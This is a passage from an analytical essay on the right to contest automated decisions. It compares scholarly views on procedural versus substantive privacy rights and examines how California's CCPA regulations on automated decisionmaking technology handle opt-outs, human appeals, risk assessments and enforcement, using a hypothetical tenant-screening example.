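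Solove gives the example of a substantive limit in a 2008 US law, which bars employers, with narrow exceptions, from obtaining workers' genetic information, whether or not any worker objects.

Cofone's objection fits a purely procedural right like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. It has less force against substantive contestation, where the law states the grounds for a challenge, though even these challenges usually settle one dispute at a time. Solove notes that Americans can correct their credit reports but have no say in the formula that turns the reports into scores.

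Stewart's second gate seems to support Cofone. All six cases lost despite full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart says they failed because of Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. But his coding of these cases is doubtful. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), one of the six, the Supreme Court rejected the claim without ruling on Section 230, and did so before the plaintiffs could demand the company's internal documents. The cases still illustrate Cofone's basic point, since evidence is of little use to someone who has no legal claim.

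In a 2024 response, Kaminski agreed with most of Cofone's argument but thought institutions matter at least as much as whether a law looks procedural or substantive. She conceded that European data protection law contains a lot of procedure, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets it in light of a charter of fundamental rights and has repeatedly strengthened it. The court becomes involved through individual claims. The "right to be forgotten", for instance, began with one man's complaint about old newspaper notices. Cofone had praised the EU's AI Act for banning some practices outright. Kaminski replied that the act gives individuals no right to sue and leaves standards bodies to decide much of the substance of its rules for high-risk systems.

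This reply is weaker in the United States, as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged more than 8,000 people as possible terrorists or other criminals because their first and last names matched names on a government list. The lead plaintiff found out from a car salesperson, and his lawsuit exposed the wider fault. Congress had given everyone affected a right to sue, but the Supreme Court held that only those whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages over the false alerts. Solove thinks the ruling left the law's accuracy requirement without real force. Kaminski, too, regrets the Court's narrow view of privacy harm, as well as the political bargains that have produced state privacy laws under which individuals can't sue.

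Relying on regulators alone has its own problems. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski argued that risk regulation, which tries to identify and reduce harms, often before they happen, works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify and gives the public few ways to take part. A company can also fill in a risk assessment as mechanically as it answers an appeal. Kaminski's suggestions include licensing, liability and design requirements, some of which are close to what Cofone wants. But substantive limits also need people to invoke them. For example, workers enforce the ban on genetic discrimination largely by filing charges with the EEOC.

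### Whether rights make matters worse

Solove and Kaminski disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Solove wants privacy law to include rights in a small supporting role, and he grants that answering requests forces companies to learn what data they hold. Kaminski (2022), in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*, calls rights necessary but not sufficient. She gives them more weight than Solove does because she expects centralised regulation without them to have predictable problems that rights can help solve. Both could still support a law that combined rights with strong duties on companies.

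Waldman (2022) goes further in *Privacy’s Rights Trap*, arguing that if individual rights are what passes for privacy legislation in the United States, the problems of the information economy will get "worse, not better". The rights he criticises include having humans in the loop of automated decisions, so his argument applies to contestation too. His warning is about laws that consist mainly of rights, but two of his reasons could also apply to a law that combines rights with systemic governance. He thinks that rights let companies decide what the law means in practice, and that they crowd out more fundamental reform.

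There is good evidence that companies can shape rights to suit themselves. Urban recounts that Honda made people fill in eight fields to opt out of the sale of their data, although it needed only two pieces of information. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a deeper problem in American employment law. Employers responded to civil rights laws by creating policies and internal grievance procedures, and judges came to accept these as signs of compliance without examining closely whether they worked. Judges could come to treat an appeals desk for AI decisions the same way.

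Regulators can force companies to change how they handle rights requests, as the CPPA did in a 2025 settlement that required Honda to pay $632,500 and redesign its process. Detailed contestation rules also leave companies less room for interpretation than broad standards do, although the study of copyright takedowns found that people seldom used even a detailed procedure. Waldman is right about the danger, but it depends partly on how the law is written and who enforces it.

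His claim about crowding out is harder to test. In *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Julie Cohen observes that almost all the privacy bills that had recently come before Congress relied mainly on individual control. That is consistent with Waldman's view, but legislators may have chosen rights because stronger limits had no chance of passing.

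Kaminski makes the opposite political judgement. She doubts that legislatures will pass privacy laws without individual rights, or that such laws would succeed. Individual rights match what many people understand privacy to mean. They may also help privacy laws survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, since American courts sometimes treat limits on the use of data as limits on speech.

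Early enforcement of California's privacy law offers a little evidence. Solove found that the state attorney general's published examples mostly concerned inadequate notices, missing opt-out links and unanswered requests. Waldman could cite this as a sign that individual rights absorb a regulator's attention. But Solove also explains that such violations are the easiest to notice and that many reach regulators through individual complaints. California's risk assessment rules also weren't yet in force, so the attorney general could not have been neglecting them.

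## How California combined individual rights with risk assessments

California's rules on automated decisions combine individual rights with systemic governance, as Kaminski and Urban recommended. But voters had already required this combination when they passed Proposition 24 in November 2020, a year before *The Right to Contest AI* appeared. Proposition 24 expanded the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write and enforce rules under it.

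The CCPA required the new agency to write rules on people's access and opt-out rights when businesses use automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The agency also had to require risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy. Under the statute, the goal of these assessments is to restrict or prohibit uses of data whose risks outweigh their benefits. The instructions to the agency don't mention a right to contest decisions.

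Urban has chaired the agency's board since 2021, but she has only one of its five votes. The statute sets most of the rules' structure, and the appeal the agency added is much narrower than the right to contest described in her article.

### The rejected tenant's rights

The rules apply only to businesses, so they exclude government bodies and many nonprofits. Most small landlords are also exempt, because the CCPA generally covers companies that have more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue or trade heavily in personal data.

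Even the tenant-screening company from the earlier example would largely fall outside the rules. The CCPA exempts most information that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, including the reports that screening companies typically sell to landlords. A tenant who loses a flat over such a report has a federal right to dispute errors in it. A similar exemption covers much of the financial data that banks collect. A better example of how California's rules work would be a property company with 5,000 flats that runs the software itself, on application forms and court records it collects directly.

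The company's software is ADMT if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), "substantially replace" means a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The software therefore falls outside the definition if a leasing agent studies each file and can overrule the score, but not if the agent automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60.

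The decision also has to be significant. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, the rules cover financial or lending services, housing, education, work and healthcare.

From January 1, 2027, the property company must give applicants a notice before it uses the software on them. According to the National Law Review, the notice must explain why the company uses the software, how it processes personal information, how much its output influences the decision, and what rights applicants have. The company may leave out trade secrets and some information about security and fraud prevention.

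An applicant can normally opt out of being judged by software, and the company must offer at least two ways to do so. Section 7220(c)(5)(C) requires the notice to describe the process the company will use instead. If that process includes similar software, a person must be involved in the way the definition requires, or the software would be ADMT too. But an applicant competing for a flat may fear losing it if the other process is slower.

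After a rejection, a rental applicant can ask for information about the software's logic and the outcome in her case. She might learn that an eviction record counted against her, and a separate CCPA right lets her ask the company to correct the record. The company has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90, so the home will probably be rented to someone else before she gets a response.

### An appeal in place of an opt-out

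Section 7221(b)(1) lets a company withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Paragraph (A) requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, to analyse it with other relevant information, and to consider whatever the applicant submits. Paragraph (B) requires the appeal to be easy to make and take few steps. The time limits for access requests also apply to appeals.

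California lets the company choose whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal, so applicants aren't guaranteed the remedy they would want. An applicant who ignored the opt-out notice and was then refused a flat has no right to appeal if the company chose the opt-out. If it chose the appeal, an applicant who objects to any machine judging her can't avoid the software. The opt-out suits people with some of the dignitary concerns Kaminski describes, while the appeal suits people who think the software got their case wrong.

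Many companies will probably prefer appeals because they cost less. If the property company rejects 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, 5% of those rejected appeal and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours a year. Having a person assess all 10,000 files at the same pace would take more than 3,300 hours. The cost of an opt-out depends on how many people use it, but the company would have to maintain a second decision process for them.

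Under the four archetypes from 2021, the appeal is a procedural contestation rule, like copyright takedowns. It is more detailed than Article 22 of the GDPR because it specifies what the reviewer must know and consider. But it lists no grounds on which an appeal must succeed. If an applicant shows that a landlord filed the eviction case against someone else with the same name, the reviewer has to consider her evidence, but the exception doesn't require him to reverse the decision.

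Job applicants may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. A business can refuse both when it uses software solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or in an educational programme, provided that the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. The business first decides for itself whether its software qualifies.

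*Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, a consumer-advocacy column, describes human review in California's rules as "a loophole for companies, not a right for customers". The column is right that companies choose whether to offer this review. But a company that relies on the exception must give every rejected applicant a qualified reviewer, and the agency can penalise it if it doesn't.

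### What risk assessments contain and who sees them

The property company must also carry out a risk assessment before it starts using the software. Businesses must do this whenever they use ADMT for a significant decision, and for some other uses of personal information, such as selling it, processing sensitive data, or using software to infer a worker's reliability from systematic observation. They have until December 31, 2027 to assess certain activities that were already under way when the rules took effect.

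The assessment must identify the company's purpose, the data it uses, how long it keeps the data, and roughly how many people it affects. It must also cover the software's logic, how the company uses the output, and the safeguards it plans. The company then weighs the benefits against harms such as discrimination and lost economic opportunities.

The written report can leave out the benefits and the harms. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says that, to simplify implementation for businesses, the agency dropped the duty to document them. A regulator may therefore learn from the report what the software does but not why the company thought it was worth the risk.

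Employees whose jobs include the activity must take part in the assessment. The company may also consult applicants, consumer groups or experts on bias, but doesn't have to. Kaminski had criticised the GDPR's impact assessments for a similar weakness.

The agency receives very little of this by default. By April 1, 2028, and every year after that, businesses must report how many assessments they carried out, for which kinds of activity, and which categories of personal information were involved. An executive must certify the report under penalty of perjury. The agency can't learn from this summary whether the property company's software makes many mistakes. The statute requires businesses to regularly submit "a risk assessment," which seems to mean more than a summary. The agency or the state attorney general can demand the full written report, and the company then has 30 days to supply it.

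Rejected applicants have no right to see that report, and the company doesn't have to publish it or include the results of appeals in its next assessment. The closest requirement is to update the assessment within 45 days of a material change, which can include numerous consumer complaints about privacy risks. If 10 applicants win appeals because of the same faulty court records, the company might decide that 10 is too few to require an update, and nobody outside the company would know that the cases had a common cause.

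### Who can enforce the rules

Violating the rules violates the CCPA. The California Privacy Protection Agency's Enforcement Division investigates possible violations, and the agency's board decides the outcome, according to its *Board decisions* page. The attorney general can also take businesses to court. Individuals can complain to the agency, but the CCPA lets them sue only over certain data breaches. If a company ignores an applicant's appeal, she must therefore persuade the agency or the attorney general to act, unless she has a claim under another law, such as a ban on housing discrimination.

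Fines can reach $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional, so a fault that affects thousands of applicants could be expensive. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) shows that the agency is willing to impose large penalties. But the agency announced that fine in November, before the ADMT duties began, so the case does not show how strictly the agency will judge appeals.

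### How the rules narrowed before the vote

The California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed the rules in November 2024 and extended the comment period to February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It published a narrower version in May, and its board voted 5–0 to adopt the rules on July 24. The human appeal was in the drafts from an early stage, and an agency fact sheet on the draft rules listed it as an exception to the opt-out.

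| | November 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Software covered** | Makes decisions or substantially facilitates human ones | Makes decisions without human involvement |
| **Significant decisions** | Also included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| **Profiling for behavioural advertising** | Covered | Dropped |
| **Notice after an adverse decision** | Required | Dropped |
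| **Risk assessments sent to the agency** | Abridged versions | Totals, categories and a certification |
| **When risks outweigh benefits** | Business must not process the data | Restricting or prohibiting the processing is a "goal" |

The change to the definition of ADMT probably matters most. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered software that "substantially facilitated" human decisions. In an earlier draft, which AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) reproduces, this meant using the software's output as a key factor. Under that test, applicants would have had rights even if a leasing agent read their files, as long as the agent relied mainly on the score. Under the final rules, they have none if the agent properly analyses the file and can change the result. The agency said it wanted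 to focus on higher-risk uses "at this time" and did not rule out widening the definition later.

Dropping the notice of an adverse decision weakens the individual rights that remain. People receive the earlier notice before the decision is made, when they have nothing to dispute. A rejected applicant must now remember that notice, or find it again, to learn how to ask for an explanation. The agency also removed a requirement that businesses, when refusing a correction request, tell the person about the right to complain to the agency or the attorney general.

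After businesses and others commented on the proposal, the agency also removed a requirement that would have mattered to the applicant with the wrong eviction record. The earlier draft required businesses to identify in their risk assessments what they were doing to maintain data quality, such as checking whether a source was reliable or measuring data-entry errors. With the requirement gone, the company can complete its assessment without asking whether the county's court records are accurate.

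The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the proposal exceeded the agency's authority by turning a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation (CalChamber, 2025). It wanted the opt-out to apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement, and the final definition comes close to that. Its legal argument is less convincing than its success might suggest. The CCPA directed the agency to write opt-out rules for automated decisionmaking technology but left the term undefined, so the agency could reasonably have chosen a wider definition.

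CalChamber also had allies in state government. Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, voted against starting the formal process in November 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency in April 2025 to limit the rules. The board approved the rules unanimously only after the agency had narrowed them.

Consumer and labour groups objected that the narrower definition would let companies exempt themselves by claiming that a human was involved. The agency can use the three-part test to reject a false claim, since a manager who approves every score doesn't meet it. But a company that thinks it is exempt doesn't have to send applicants a notice, so they may never learn that they have grounds to complain. The agency would probably need an audit or a whistleblower to find out that the company wasn't exempt.

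### The agency's work in 2026

In 2026 the agency began building the capacity for such audits. The agency's Audits Division said in August that its first audit of a whole sector would target the gig economy, according to the law firm WSGR. Alston & Bird's *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny of Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026) lists oversight of ADMT among the division's future priorities, along with public reporting and a portal where businesses will submit information about their risk assessments.

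Gig platforms use software to offer jobs and set pay. The earlier draft's first example of a business that needs a risk assessment was a ride-hailing company that allocates rides and sets fares. But the final rules cover the assignment of work only for employees, and many gig workers are independent contractors. A driver could therefore have a right to information about the software that sets her pay but not about the software used to offer her rides.

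The agency also looked at why people find their privacy rights hard to use. On November 5 its board held a public session on notices and privacy rights. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *November 5* (2026) meeting page lists the computer scientist Lorrie Faith Cranor among the speakers.

Agency staff presented proposals the next day. In *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, Anderson and McCulloh recommended an online tool that would let people write a single request covering all their applicable CCPA rights, and a matching web form for businesses. They also wanted to ban obstacles such as repeated CAPTCHAs, duplicate forms and pages that companies hide from search engines. In *Notices & Disclosures*, Zhao and Shaikh (2026) proposed a short summary at the top of every privacy policy, with easy access to the forms people use to exercise their rights.

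These proposals would help a rejected applicant ask for an explanation. They would help less with an appeal, because she would still need evidence, and they don't restore the notice of an adverse decision. Solove has criticised an agency advertisement with the message that "the ball is in your court", and the slogan fits his complaint that privacy rights leave individuals to protect themselves. Simpler forms reduce the effort, but people still have to start the process themselves.

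On December 4 the California Privacy Protection Agency opened a formal rulemaking on browsers' opt-out signals, which apply to the sale and sharing of data but not to automated decision-making technology (ADMT). However, the amendments planned in its November agenda had also included section 7157 on risk assessment submissions, section 7221 on the ADMT opt-out and section 7222 on access to ADMT. *CalPrivacy Releases Notice of Proposed Regulatory Action for Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS)* (2026) describes changes to the signals, wider reporting and "technical revisions", but does not mention a new right to appeal or a duty to publish risk assessments.

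More businesses would have to report figures on the privacy requests they receive, but the new figures the law firms describe cover opt-out signals, not appeals. The public can comment until January 20, 2027, so the existing text will still apply when the ADMT duties begin on January 1. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported that the agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, is leaving and will start a new job in January.
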